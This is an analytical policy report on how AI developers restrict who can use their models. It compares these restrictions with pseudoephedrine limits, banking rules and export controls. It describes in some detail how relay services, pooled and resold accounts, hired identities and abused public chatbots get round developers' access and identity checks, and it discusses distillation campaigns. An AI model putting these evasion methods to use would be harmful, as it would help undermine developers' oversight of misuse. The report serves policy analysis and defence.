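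A cook who wants 90 grams of pseudoephedrine a month needs ten buyers to stay under the 9-gram per-person limit. If each buyer has a 2% chance of being caught, the chance that all ten escape is 0.98^10, or about 82%, so police catch at least one about 18% of the time. The 2% is an illustration, since nobody has measured the real figure.

| Number of buyers | Each runs a 2% risk | Each runs a 10% risk |
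|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 10% |
| 10 | 18% | 65% |
| 20 | 33% | 88% |
| 50 | 64% | 99% |

Halving the limit would force the cook to find 20 buyers and raise the chance of an arrest from 18% to 33%. If the original ten buyers each run the same 2% risk every month, the chance that police catch at least one within a year is about 91%. A per-person limit can therefore work quite well against an organiser who needs a large and steady supply, as long as p is above zero. But if a sale to a smurf looks the same as a sale to someone with a cold, p may be very close to zero, and using fifty buyers instead of ten would add little risk.

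The operation can also continue after an arrest. If each of ten buyers has a 2% chance of arrest each month, the organiser loses one buyer every five months on average and can hire another. The limit seriously disrupts the operation only if an arrested buyer leads police to the organiser.

The formula holds only if the buyers' risks are independent, and in real rings they often are not. If all ten buyers carry documents from the same forger, one discovery may expose the whole ring, though forgeries good enough to pass every check would protect it. In the extreme case where police catch either everyone or nobody, the chance of any arrest stays at 2% however many buyers there are. But each recruit is also another person who might talk, so p rises as the ring grows, which the formula does not take into account.

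### Ledgers, liability and alerts

A shared ledger works against a person who visits many shops because it makes q a limit per person instead of per person per shop. An organiser who used to send one buyer to ten pharmacies now has to find ten buyers. The ledger depends on reliable identification, as the Tennessee ring showed, and it has to cover everywhere that buyers can easily reach, since Oregon's cooks shopped in Washington.

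Making buyers criminally liable makes them more expensive to recruit. A student might accept $50 to buy cold medicine but refuse to buy a gun at the risk of 15 years in prison. Liability deters buyers only if they know about the law and think someone could trace the purchase to them. Gun buyers have reason to worry because the gun still exists and has a serial number. Pseudoephedrine is used up in making methamphetamine, so only an entry in a sales log, perhaps under a false name, links it to the buyer. Liability also does little to deter people who are desperate or don't understand what they are doing, and recruiters seek out some of these people.

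Volume alerts help when a ring's purchases form a pattern. US gun dealers must report anyone who buys several handguns within five days, which exposes straw purchasers who buy quickly. Alerts can also target someone already under suspicion. A drug task force in Tennessee set NPLEx to send an email whenever a particular suspect bought pseudoephedrine, and found that the suspect was selling it to a cook in Mississippi. Alerts about individuals are much less useful against a ring whose members each buy an ordinary amount. To catch them, investigators have to find what connects the buyers, such as purchases at the same shop within the same hour, but many innocent customers will share that connection.

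AI developers could use all three measures against people who pay others to open accounts. But a methamphetamine cook has to buy in quantity, while a person misusing a model may need only a few answers. If one working piece of attack code is enough, Q is smaller than any limit that would still let legitimate researchers do their work, so the attacker needs only one account and the chance of detection stays at p. Gun laws are the closer comparison here, since a murderer needs only one gun and one friend willing to buy it.

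## Resold accounts and hired identities

People who cannot open an account with an AI developer, or who find its prices too high, can buy access through someone else's account. The trade seems to be mostly Chinese, since Anthropic and OpenAI do not offer their models in China. It combines straw purchasing, because the accounts are in other people's names, with smurfing, because sellers spread requests over many accounts.

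### Suppliers, pools, relays and buyers

Qian's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* describes a supply chain in which most participants run one or two links and never deal with the rest.

Some of the suppliers at the top register or acquire accounts in bulk, and others provide the foreign phone numbers and payment cards that make an account look like an ordinary foreign customer's. Some of the supply comes from people who sell capacity they have paid for but don't use. Some also comes from stolen cards, though Qian could not establish how much.

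Operators then pool the accounts, spread the work across them and replace any that the developer bans. A relay service, which the same operator often runs, forwards customers' requests to the model through the pool and returns the answers. Its customers include programmers, companies, app makers and smaller resellers.

The businesses in these layers also support each other. In *80,000 relay servers help users in China*, Markovic (2026) reports that one widely used relay program has 26 commercial sponsors. Fifteen of them sell access to models through relays, seven sell internet connections that appear to come from private homes, and two sell AI accounts.

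The developer sees the pool's accounts but not the customers behind them. Each request comes from the relay's internet address, under an account the pool has chosen, and is charged to a supplier's card. The person who wrote it has dealt only with the relay. Ten strangers may share an account, and any of them may also be using nine others. If the developer bans an account, the pool moves the customers using it to another, and they may not notice.

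Relays defeat user restrictions much more thoroughly than task restrictions. If a request reaches the real Claude, Anthropic's computers still process it, and its classifiers can still block it. Qian therefore goes too far in concluding that the relay operator, not the developer, controls how the model runs for the relay's users.

### The distillation campaigns

Some buyers want a model's answers so they can train another model on them, which is called distillation. CNAS (2026), a US think tank, notes that developers often do this legitimately, for example to make smaller versions of their own models. The leading US developers forbid customers to use distillation to build competing models.

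Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese AI companies of distilling Claude. It counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company | Exchanges | What it sought, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and replies to politically sensitive questions that would satisfy censors |
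| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, tool use, data analysis and computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use by AI agents |

The accounts averaged roughly 670 exchanges each, a number a busy programmer could easily reach. Individual requests could also look ordinary. One typical prompt asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. Anthropic became suspicious because variations of such prompts arrived tens of thousands of times, across hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

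The companies accessed Claude through commercial relay services. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed requests from unrelated customers with the distillation requests, which made the distillation requests harder to pick out.

Even so, Anthropic could sometimes identify who was using the pool. It says that request metadata led it to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. It caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, and saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

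Anthropic published its conclusions without the records behind them. It competes with all three companies, and it used the findings to argue for US export controls, which it already supported. Others have since made similar accusations, including a White House memo in April that described distillation through "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" and a joint warning from three US security agencies in September. These statements support Anthropic's account, although the government may have relied partly on evidence from the AI companies. The totals leave out any campaign that Anthropic did not detect.

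These campaigns stood out because of their volume. A single request for attack code through the same relay would not.

### The size of the market

News reports in September 2026 gave two very different counts of relay servers, about 10,800 and 80,000, both from the security firm Team Cymru. Markovic explains that the firm's researchers confirmed 10,867 relays in eight days of scanning data, and that the number later grew to more than 80,000. Cimpanu (2026), in *Network of 10,000 AI servers masks Chinese malicious activity*, rounded the first count. Further scanning could also find relays that already existed, so the difference between the counts does not measure the market's growth.

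A server count is a poor guide to the number of customers, because a relay may serve anywhere from a few friends to thousands of strangers. In one US cluster, more than 4,000 internet addresses in China and Hong Kong connected to 304 relays. That is about 13 addresses per relay, but nobody has shown that this cluster is typical. In eight days its users uploaded about 14 terabytes and downloaded more than 7.

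Seventeen relays sent traffic directly to Anthropic. They uploaded 58 times as much data as they downloaded, which Markovic says could be consistent with large-scale automated querying. Ordinary programming could also produce that ratio, because a coding assistant may send many files along with a short question. A company collecting answers to train on would presumably want long ones, which would lower the ratio. Team Cymru could not read the requests or the replies, so it could not tell which explanation was right.

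Other evidence suggests how openly people sell access. According to The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*, an occupant of one Beijing office building said that six of its roughly 30 tenants sold access to Claude. Chainalysis' *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026) surveyed 100 relay services and found that 40% accepted cryptocurrency as well as payment through Chinese apps. Payments from wallets with suspected Chinese links rose in the days after US companies released new models. Chainalysis, which sells tools for tracing cryptocurrency, acknowledges that its data cannot confirm why.

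Qian found that relays usually charged 1 yuan, or about 14 US cents, for usage that officially costs a dollar. Across the market, prices were 70–90% below official prices.

### The audit of unofficial resellers

A relay's customer cannot easily tell which model produced a response, so a seller can charge for an expensive model, send the request to a cheap one and keep the difference.

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined the published code of 92 projects that called commercial models, drawn from papers at two major AI conferences in 2024. Twenty-one of the projects used at least one unofficial reseller. The researchers then searched for the same resellers in other projects, repeating the search until nothing new appeared. In total, they found 17 resellers and 187 academic papers that had used them. Individuals who did not clearly identify themselves ran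 15 of the 17 resellers.

The researchers then chose three resellers that were popular, open to the public and sold a wide range of models. They bought access to eight models from each, 24 in all, and compared them with the same models bought from the developers. (Qian's article mistakenly says that the study audited all 17.)

Zhang and colleagues used a technique called fingerprinting to check which model was answering. Models respond in characteristic ways to specially chosen questions, so software can compare a reseller's answers with those of known models. Eleven of the 24 failed the check, and another three differed substantially from the official model. In some cases the answers matched a different model from the one on sale. The researchers treat such a match as evidence of substitution but not as proof, because fingerprinting results are probabilistic.

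Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% of questions on a medical test correctly when the researchers bought access from Google, and about 37% when they bought it from any of the three resellers. On safety tests, some resold models gave less harmful answers than the official ones, while others scored nearly twice as high for harmfulness.

The researchers acknowledge that three resellers cannot represent the whole market. They tested models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek but none from Anthropic, so the results do not give a substitution rate for Claude. Still, the results are a reason to doubt that everyone who pays for a restricted model receives it.

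### Accounts in Indonesian names

Anthropic began checking some users' identities in April 2026. In *Anthropic's ID Verification Imperils Chinese Founders*, Osawa describes a co-founder of a Beijing start-up who lost access to Claude Code the week the checks began, though he did not know whether the new policy was the cause. Anthropic checks only some users, and Qian was still using Claude from mainland China without having been checked.

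Sellers who face an identity check can try to fake an identity or hire a real person to pass the check. Antipov (2026) reports in *Паспортный контроль Claude породил странный бизнес* that members of Chinese forums were discussing services that use AI to forge documents. They complained about the quality of the images and warned that the operators might be collecting customers' photographs.

Hiring a person avoids the forgery. According to Antipov, the Hong Kong news outlet HK01 found advertisements for Claude accounts registered to Indonesians, priced at 350 to 2,400 yuan (about $50 to $340) depending on the subscription. The sellers did not guarantee that Anthropic would leave the accounts alone.

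Antipov also summarises a story from the Indonesian outlet Tirto.id about a viral post on the Chinese social network RedNote. The post's author claimed to have ridden 1,500 kilometres by motorcycle from Bali to Sumatra. In the countryside, he supposedly offered villagers cash to take part in identity checks so that he could resell the resulting accounts. Nobody has independently confirmed that any such deal took place.

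Bhyllabus l'énigme's *Promo Saham Gratis dan Jasa KYC Claude* (2026), a post on an Indonesian blog, compares this with another story from social media. An Indonesian share-trading app had offered new users free shares worth 100,000 rupiah. People reportedly went to poor villages, signed up the residents, sold the shares and paid the villagers in rice. The blog warns that neither story has been independently confirmed and that nothing shows the same people were involved in both.

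The story about the villagers is plausible even if the motorcyclist invented it. Qian, relying on informal conversations and desk research, says that agents recruit people in poorer countries in Africa and Latin America to complete identity checks in person. Worldcoin, which scans people's irises to establish that each user is a different person, is a precedent. Black-market merchants gathered scans in Cambodia and Kenya and sold them for under $30.

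There is no obvious way for an identity check to detect a hired person, who passes using their real identity but doesn't intend to use the account. A developer could ask for a new selfie later, but the seller might be able to pay the same person again.

The seller may also lose an account after it passes the check. Chinese users complain that Anthropic has banned accounts that had passed verification. In September, Persona, which runs the checks, introduced a way to re-examine suspicious ones after they are complete. Antipov notes that nobody outside the companies knows whether Anthropic uses it or how well it detects hired people.

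The people who lend their faces may be harmed later. Qian points out that a seller who holds someone's documents and face scan can reuse them, for example to open a bank account for fraud, and leave that person to deal with the police.

### Price as a measure of the barrier

Much of the price relays charge for Claude depends on things that have little to do with Anthropic's restrictions. So even if relays sell Claude at a tenth of the official price, it doesn't follow that getting round the restrictions costs them almost nothing.

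Some operators divide a flat-rate subscription among several customers, whose combined usage is worth far more than the subscription costs. Others collect promotional credit. A seller who pays with a stolen card gets the model for almost nothing, and could charge very little even if passing the identity check were expensive. A seller who substitutes a cheap model may not need an account with the restricted model's developer.

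Relay operators can keep every request and answer, and they may also make money by selling these records, since examples of programmers solving real problems are valuable for training models. Several Chinese developers told Qian that operators offer cheap access mainly to attract customers and profit from the records. Nobody has verified how many operators sell the records or to whom.

The cost of the identity check depends on how long an account lasts. Suppose an account costs A dollars to acquire and provides the pool with V dollars' worth of use, at official prices, before the developer bans it. The account then adds A/V dollars to the cost of each dollar's worth of use.

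If the developer bans a $50 account after $1,000 of use, the account costs 5 cents per dollar of use. A relay charging 14 cents could cover that. If the ban came after $100 of use, the cost would be 50 cents, and the relay would lose money unless it had another source of income. These amounts are only illustrative, but fast bans may do as much as a stricter check to make resale unprofitable.

The prices HK01 found are better evidence than the relays' prices, because they are for accounts in a real person's name. But they vary with the subscription, which suggests that the buyer is partly paying for the subscription. If even the cheapest account includes a subscription, the hired identity adds less than $50. The buyer also risks a ban, so lasting access costs more than the advertised price.

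These prices are for ordinary accounts. A villager's passport would not be enough for OpenAI's Daybreak Red or for Mythos, because those programmes also check the applicant's organisation and its work. A seller would have to recruit an employee of an approved customer or set up a convincing false company, and either would probably cost more than $50.

The price may hardly matter to a dangerous buyer. A student who wants daily homework help might give up if access cost ten times as much, but a $340 account would not deter someone planning to extort millions of dollars from a hospital.

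### Ordinary buyers and dangerous ones

Most buyers seem to want fairly ordinary help. WIRED's *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions* found engineers and academics in China who preferred Claude to Chinese models for writing code. Qian lists professors, students, technology workers and hobbyists among the customers. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, says buyers want low prices, access from blocked regions and, in some cases, data for distillation. The papers that Zhang and colleagues traced show that many academics also buy from resellers.

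This does not show that dangerous users are absent. Interviews reach people who are willing to talk about what they do. If one customer in 10,000 were planning an attack, a survey of 100 customers would have a 99% chance of including no such customer, and an attacker who was surveyed would probably lie. Traffic figures don't help identify attackers either, unless somebody can read the requests.

There is some direct evidence that criminals use relays. Cimpanu reports that relays hide activity from hacked AI accounts and power illegal services, such as apps that make fake nude pictures. MITRE's *AI Service Proxies*, an entry in a catalogue of attack techniques, warns that attackers may use relays for hacking, targeted phishing and distillation, but doesn't estimate how many do. People with harmful aims certainly gain access to Claude by some route. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse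 of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in areas including cyberattacks, fraud and biological misuse.

Ordinary customers unintentionally help the dangerous ones. Their payments keep the pools supplied with accounts, and their requests make harmful requests harder to detect. Building such a network alone would cost an attacker much more.

But planning a crime through a relay is risky because the operator can read everything, and Qian reports warnings from Chinese developers about fraud and blackmail based on leaked records. The answers may come from a weaker model than the customer paid for, and the real model's task restrictions still apply. A cautious attacker might prefer to buy an account, which hides the requests from the relay operator but puts them all under one name, where the model's developer can examine them.

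### Acting against the sellers

Feldman (2026) argues in *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* that the US government has the tools to go after the resellers. Many advertise openly, so finding them should not be hard. Those who live in China and take payment in yuan through Chinese apps are harder to punish, because they are largely beyond the reach of US courts.

China could act against relays itself. Its rules require AI services to register and pass a security assessment, so most relays are illegal there too, according to Qian. But small ones generally escape punishment, and Qian thinks the government is not especially motivated to keep its developers away from US models. Still, *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models* (Jiang, 2026) reports that the Ministry of State Security warned developers about relays in June. The ministry was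 concerned about leaks of users' data, which gives China its own reason to restrict relays, though a different one from US developers'.

Tracing payments would cover only part of the trade. Investigators can trace many cryptocurrency payments, but 60% of the services in Chainalysis' survey did not accept them.

Developers can also block the relays' servers, and Team Cymru has given the affected companies the addresses it found. However, an operator who loses a server can rent another. The first 10,867 relays were also spread over 457 networks, and no hosting provider had more than about 11% of them, so persuading one provider to cooperate would leave most of the relays running.

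Targeting the software instead would be difficult, even though two open-source programs ran all but 58 of those relays. Other programmers have made more than 8,000 copies of the newer one, and those copies would remain if the original were removed. Companies also use similar software legitimately, to manage employees' access to models and reduce costs.

Anthropic has focused on the supply of accounts and on detection. It has built classifiers that look for distillation and coordinated activity across accounts, and it shares what it finds with other AI companies and cloud providers. In February it was also developing ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training rival models without making them worse for customers. This is difficult because clear, well-reasoned answers are useful for both purposes.

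It also tightened verification for educational accounts, start-ups and security research programmes, the routes that fraudsters had exploited most often. These schemes offer easier or cheaper access to people whom a developer particularly wants to help. Stricter checks will turn away some of those people, but looser checks will let fraudsters add more accounts to the pools.

Changing prices might also help. Part of the relays' advantage comes from the gap between the price of a flat subscription and the much higher price of paying for each request. A developer could narrow that gap by limiting heavy use, but that would also hurt honest subscribers who use the model all day.

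## Whether selling only to enterprises limits the end users

Ordinary business contracts allow enterprise customers to build models into products for other people, so these customers can openly let strangers use a model. Relay operators, by contrast, have to hide what they do because developers forbid it.

Developers reserve some sensitive models for organisations, as OpenAI does with Daybreak Red and Anthropic does with Mythos. This limits who can sign the contract, but the number of end users and whether anyone knows who they are depend on what the customer does with the model.

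### From one customer to many users

A firm may give the model to its own staff, whose identities it already knows. On ChatGPT Enterprise, each employee has a separate account, so OpenAI can tell them apart, though it has usually not checked their identity documents. Under OpenAI's *Service terms*, the firm's administrators may be able to add, suspend and remove users and see logs of what they do. But if the firm connects the model to an in-house tool, every request may arrive under the firm's own API key, and the model's developer then cannot tell how many people are using it.

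A firm may also build the model into a product for its clients. If a software company sells a claims assistant to an insurer, the model's developer knows the software company and the software company knows the insurer, but only the insurer knows which clerk is using the assistant.

An enterprise customer may offer the model to the public, for example through a shopping assistant, or resell direct access to it. Visitors to a shopping site often don't log in, so perhaps nobody knows who they are. A reseller knows its own customers, but those customers may have users of their own.

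| What the customer does | Who can identify the end user | What the developer sees |
|---|---|---|
| Gives staff named accounts | The employer | One account per employee |
| Builds an in-house tool | The employer, if the tool requires a login | The firm's account |
| Builds a product for clients | The client | The firm's account, perhaps with a code for each user |
| Offers a product to the public | The firm, if visitors log in; otherwise perhaps nobody | The firm's account, perhaps with a code for each user or visit |
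| Resells plain access | The reseller or one of its customers | The reseller's account, perhaps with a code for each user |

Anthropic's partnership with Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), an Indian technology services company, shows how an enterprise customer can extend a model's reach far beyond its own employees. In June 2026, Anthropic announced that TCS would give Claude to 50,000 of its employees in 56 countries. TCS would also build Claude into products it runs for clients, such as claims processing for insurers and lending advice for banks. One TCS business, Diligenta, handles life insurance and pensions in Britain and plans to use Claude to improve service for more than 22 million policyholders.

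Anthropic did not specify whether the policyholders would use Claude directly. If Diligenta's staff use it on their behalf, the people writing requests are still employees. But if the policyholders use it themselves, Anthropic has given access to as many people as live in some countries by approving one company.

Suppose, for illustration, that one person in 100,000 would misuse the model. A group of 50,000 employees would then have a 39% chance of including at least one such person, and a group of 22 million policyholders would include about 220. This hardly matters for ordinary Claude models, because the same people can open their own accounts, but it would matter a great deal if a developer sold a restricted model on the same terms.

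### What the contracts pass on

A developer that sells only to enterprises has no contract with their end users, so it holds the customer responsible for them. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* lets a customer use Claude in products for "its own customers and end users", who must follow the same usage policy and regional limits. The terms add that "Customer is responsible for all activity under its account." If one user breaks the usage policy, Anthropic may suspend all of the customer's access. If someone sues Anthropic over the violation, the customer must cover the claim, and the usual cap on damages (a year's fees) does not apply.

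OpenAI's terms are similar. Under the version that the US government approved in April for its own purchases, a customer "may not resell or lease access to its Account", and only one person may use each end-user account (OpenAI, 2026). A fuller version from 2025 also forbids trading API keys. It allows OpenAI to ask a customer to suspend a user who breaks the rules, and to suspend the user itself if the customer is slow to act.

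One customer can also be a whole corporate group. OpenAI's 2025 agreement lets a customer's affiliates work under its account, and the current agreement makes the customer "responsible and liable for all acts and omissions of its Affiliates", according to ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in companies' terms.

The bans on resale still let firms sell products built on a model. Anthropic, for example, forbids customers to resell its services "except as expressly approved by Anthropic", but its terms allow a firm to sell a writing assistant built on Claude. If the assistant answers any question its users type, they have something close to Claude itself. The published terms do not specify how much a firm must add for its offering to count as a product rather than resale.

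Regional limits also depend on the customer to enforce them. A company in Paris would break its contract by offering its Claude app in Beijing, but Anthropic relies on the company to check where its users are.

Neither company's general terms specify how a customer should check who its users are. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* advises customers to require users to register and log in, and adds that asking for a credit card or identity card reduces the risk further. A customer that ignores this advice does not lose access for that reason alone.

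The developers also have little power to inspect their customers. Anthropic's customers must cooperate with reasonable requests for information, including requests to verify their identity and use of the service. Anthropic could use this term to investigate a suspicious customer, but it is much weaker than a right to examine the customer's list of users. OpenAI's 2025 agreement has an audit clause, but the clause gives rights to customers, who may see reports on OpenAI's security.

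### Identifiers for end users

Developers can ask the customer to tag each request with a code that stands for the person who made it. The code might be a scrambled version of the user's email address, or a session number for a visitor who has not logged in. The developer can then see that forty worrying requests came from the same person, without learning that person's name.

OpenAI's *Safety checks* says that if OpenAI suspects a user is breaking its rules, it may hold back the answer while it runs further checks. If it is confident, it blocks the user's identifier from its models and cannot unblock it. Currently, it may restrict identifiers for risky or suspicious activity in biology or chemistry. The customer has to stop the blocked person from opening another account, because OpenAI would see only a new identifier.

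Identifiers are "recommended but not required", but customers have a good reason to send them. After repeated violations, OpenAI first returns errors and sends a warning email. If the risky requests continue, usually for more than seven days, it cuts off the whole organisation. Sending identifiers makes it more likely that only one user loses access.

Intermediaries pass the codes along. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* explains how the company's gateway, which connects customers to many developers' models, forwards them to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. OpenRouter, which sells access to many models through one account, warns that requests without a code share one identity, so a block that one person triggers can affect everyone on the account.

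Identifiers work well when the customer is honest and the user is not. They are much less effective against a dishonest customer, who could give one person a hundred codes so that no single code shows heavy use. They also rarely link a person's activity across companies, so someone who uses three apps will usually have three unrelated codes and can divide a project among them.

### Public chatbots as free models

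In December 2023, visitors to the website of a Chevrolet dealer in Watsonville, California, discovered that its sales chatbot would write computer code for them. A company called Fullpath had supplied the dealer with the chatbot, which ran on ChatGPT. OpenAI's technology therefore reached these visitors through two businesses, neither of which needed to know who they were.

The visitors were mostly joking, but other people do this for money. In *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud*, Lenhard (2026) recalls that abusers targeted the support chatbot of a company where he worked as an engineer. He lists unguarded support bots among the sources that relay services can use to answer their customers' requests. Some relay operators also collect accounts for coding tools built on the models, since an account with an app can be as useful to them as an account with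 the developer. Lenhard does not name other companies whose support bots were abused or estimate how many there are, so we can't tell from his account how common the method is.

In most of these cases, the main harm is the bill for using the model. The dealer's visitors, for example, got help they could have had from ChatGPT for free. A help chat built on a model with reduced safeguards would be much worse, because every visitor would get the reduced safeguards too.

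A firm can prevent this without identifying its users. OpenAI suggests letting people choose from a menu instead of typing freely, limiting the length of questions and answers, and replying with existing help articles where possible. A bot that can only pick an article cannot write attack code for anyone. Restricting the bot's tasks in this way is probably more dependable for a public product than requiring users to log in.

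### When a cloud platform makes the sale

Many firms buy models through a cloud platform they already use. Anthropic's *Introducing the Claude Platform on AWS* compares the two ways Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers Claude. Anthropic runs the service on the Claude Platform, while AWS runs it on Amazon Bedrock and processes the data within its own systems.

A new Bedrock customer may have to fill in a form before using Claude. According to AWS's *Request access to models*, the customer gives the company's name, website and industry, its intended use of the models, and whether the users will be inside the company, outside it or both. Students can link to a personal project instead of a company website. AWS grants access as soon as the customer successfully submits the form, and one submission can cover all of an organisation's accounts. Customers who connect through Bedrock's "mantle" endpoint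 do not need to complete the form. Nobody appears to check customers' answers before access begins.

Anthropic's usage policy and region limits still apply to Bedrock customers and their users, under AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*. But Anthropic can see less of what they do, and how much it can see changed during 2026. In April, AWS did not share requests or answers with model developers, though it might send them anonymised statistics from its classifiers. When Claude Fable 5 came out in June, Bedrock customers at first had to agree to share their traffic with Anthropic. InfoQ (2026) reported objections, including one from a customer with health records that it could legally share with AWS but not with Anthropic. ConductAtlas (2026) recorded that AWS changed its terms later that month so that it could notify Anthropic of metadata in requests to Anthropic's models.

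By November, AWS's *Data retention* stated that AWS would do any human review of Fable traffic itself and would not share the content with Anthropic. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS may email the account holder to ask about suspected misuse and can suspend customers who do not reply.

This arrangement protects customers' data, and AWS may know a business better than Anthropic does because it has billed that business for years. However, if someone sends half of a suspicious project to Anthropic directly and half through Bedrock, Anthropic and AWS each see only half. Vercel also forwards user codes to Claude on Bedrock, but AWS runs that service, so the codes may not reach Anthropic.

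Resellers can add more companies between the developer and the end user. Chen announced in *Amazon Bedrock Now Available for Partner Resale* that AWS's partners could resell Bedrock, with "certain limitations" on Anthropic's models. Anthropic separately approves resellers of its models, according to Opti9, an approved reseller that calls the process rigorous. But approving a reseller does not mean approving its customers. Cloudvisor, another authorised reseller, offers Claude to more than 2,000 start-ups with no minimum spend. Westcon-Comstor is a distributor, so its partners can offer the models to their own customers. Four companies could therefore stand between the developer and a person using a start-up's app: AWS, a distributor, a reseller and the start-up.

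### How banks treat their customers' customers

Banks have a similar problem with correspondent banking. A small bank in Ghana that needs to make payments in dollars may hold an account at a large bank in New York. When a cocoa exporter in Accra pays an American supplier, the money passes through that account, but the exporter is a customer of the Ghanaian bank, and the New York bank may know very little about the exporter. Criminals have used this arrangement to move money through banks that would not have accepted them as customers.

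Regulators do not generally expect the New York bank to investigate the exporter. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets anti-money-laundering standards, said so in guidance in 2016, and US regulators took the same position that year. Such a duty would be very expensive, and many large banks had already closed accounts in poorer countries to avoid risk.

The New York bank has to investigate the Ghanaian bank instead. It must understand the Ghanaian bank's business, how well the government supervises that bank, and how good the bank's controls are. US law forbids accounts for shell banks, which have no physical presence anywhere. For some riskier foreign banks, the US bank must also find out whether they let other banks use the account.

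The rules are stricter where the foreign bank's customers can use the account directly, for example by writing cheques on it. Under the task force's standard, the large bank must then satisfy itself that the foreign bank has checked those customers and can hand over the details on request. This arrangement is the closest parallel to a public app, whose users send their own words to the model.

US banks also have to pass on the sender's name, address and account number with transfers of $3,000 or more. An AI developer gets at most a code for the end user, and only if the customer chooses to send one. The US government can also demand records from a foreign bank that has an account at a US bank. If the foreign bank refuses, the government can order the US bank to close the account within ten business days.

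AI developers ask much less of most business customers. OpenAI's biology programme, which asks organisations about their access reviews and insider-threat controls, comes closer to what a correspondent bank would want to know. But copying the banks entirely would be difficult. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) points out that customer checks work better for a few large clients renting computers to train models than for large numbers of small requests, many of them generated by software.

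### When an enterprise limit holds

Selling only to enterprises limits the end users if the customer may use the model only internally, each employee has a named seat, the contract forbids resale and use in products for outsiders, and the developer can inspect the records. The authorised users are then a subset of the firm's staff and can be listed.

Each condition closes a different gap. If the firm can build products for outsiders, its clients' staff or the public become users. Unless access is limited to named users, any number of people inside the firm can share a single key. A ban on resale stops an honest firm from passing on direct access to the model, and gives the developer grounds to act against a dishonest one. Without a right to inspect, the developer has only the firm's word that it is meeting the other conditions.

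OpenAI's Daybreak comes fairly close to limiting the end users, because it grants access employee by employee and bans resale and products for outside users. Ordinary business contracts allow such products, so selling only to enterprises on those terms mainly limits who pays. Even a strict contract can fail if a contractor shares a login, as one reportedly did with Mythos Preview in April 2026.

Some people would answer that the kind of customer matters more than the terms of the contract. A large company can be sued, and it has a reputation and assets to lose. If one employee's misuse could end access to the model for 50,000 colleagues, the company has a strong reason to monitor how its staff use it. It also has tools for this that no developer has, such as personnel files, managers and control over work computers.

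This is a good argument for preferring a well-known company to an anonymous account. But the risk to its reputation makes a company careful only if its managers expect someone to trace the misuse back to them, and it may not deter an employee who plans to leave anyway. HSBC had as much to lose as almost any company, yet US prosecutors found that its American bank had put Mexico in its lowest risk category and failed to monitor more than $670 billion in transfers from HSBC's Mexican bank. Drug traffickers had laundered at least $881 million through the American bank, and in 2012 HSBC agreed to pay about $1.9 billion over the failures.

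Ansari reviewed twenty ways to govern models in use and found that commercial technology already supported fifteen of them, assuming that the deployer (the firm that puts the model into service) cooperates. Large companies will usually cooperate, but a start-up that registered last month has less reason to, because it has hardly any reputation to lose. It can still become an enterprise customer with a website and a description of what it plans to build.

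## How export control checks end users and end uses

Business customers of AI developers often only have to describe what they plan to do with a model, and the description may go unchecked. By contrast, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that controls exports of dual-use goods, expects exporters to pay attention to who will end up with the goods and how they will be used. It can also send an officer to the buyer's premises to check whether what the buyer said was true.

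### The exporter's checks

A triggered spark gap is a fast high-voltage switch. Hospitals use it in machines that break up kidney stones, but it can also help to detonate a nuclear weapon. Suppose a medical supplier abroad orders 200 of them from a US manufacturer. Under the Export Administration Regulations, whose part 732 sets out the order of the questions, the manufacturer does roughly the following:

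1. Classify the item. The government's control list gives each item a code and a reason for control, which for spark gaps is nuclear proliferation.
2. Check the destination. A chart shows which countries need a licence for that reason.
3. Screen everyone in the deal against government lists. The Entity List names parties that generally cannot receive controlled goods without a licence, and the Unverified List names firms that BIS tried to check and could not confirm as genuine.
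4. Ask what the buyer wants the item for.
5. Look for warning signs, such as an order far larger than a medical supplier could need.
6. Where the rules or the risk call for it, get a signed end-user statement, in which the buyer declares the intended use and promises not to pass the goods on without permission.
7. Apply for a licence if the sale needs one. According to BIS's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025, the agency processed about 30,500 applications in calendar year 2025 and took 62 days on average.
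8. Keep the records and cooperate with later checks.

The effect of being on the Entity List depends partly on which administration is in office. BIS reports that the Biden administration granted over 2,100 licences for companies on the list, while the Trump administration granted 16 new ones in the last nine months of 2025.

A list of dangerous goods can't include everything a weapons laboratory needs, because some of it is ordinary equipment such as pumps and valves. Part 744 of the regulations therefore contains "catch-all" rules, which require a licence even for an unlisted item if the exporter knows that it is for a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon, a missile, or certain military uses.

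The European Union's 2021 dual-use regulation has a similar clause in Article 4. An exporter needs authorisation for an unlisted item if the authorities have told it that the item may be intended for weapons of mass destruction, for military use in a country under an arms embargo, or as a part for illegally exported military goods. An exporter that knows of such a purpose must tell the authorities, who decide whether it needs authorisation. Member states can extend this duty to exporters that only have grounds for suspicion.

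Catch-all rules deal with much the same problem as user restrictions on a general-purpose model. Inspecting a product such as a pump does not reveal what the buyer will do with it, so the rules depend on what the seller knows.

### What a seller counts as knowing

Under US law, a seller who deliberately ignores the facts can still have "knowledge" of a violation. The law firm Davis Polk, explaining how BIS applies the term to banks, notes that it includes awareness that a violation is highly probable. BIS can infer knowledge from conscious disregard of the facts or from wilful blindness.

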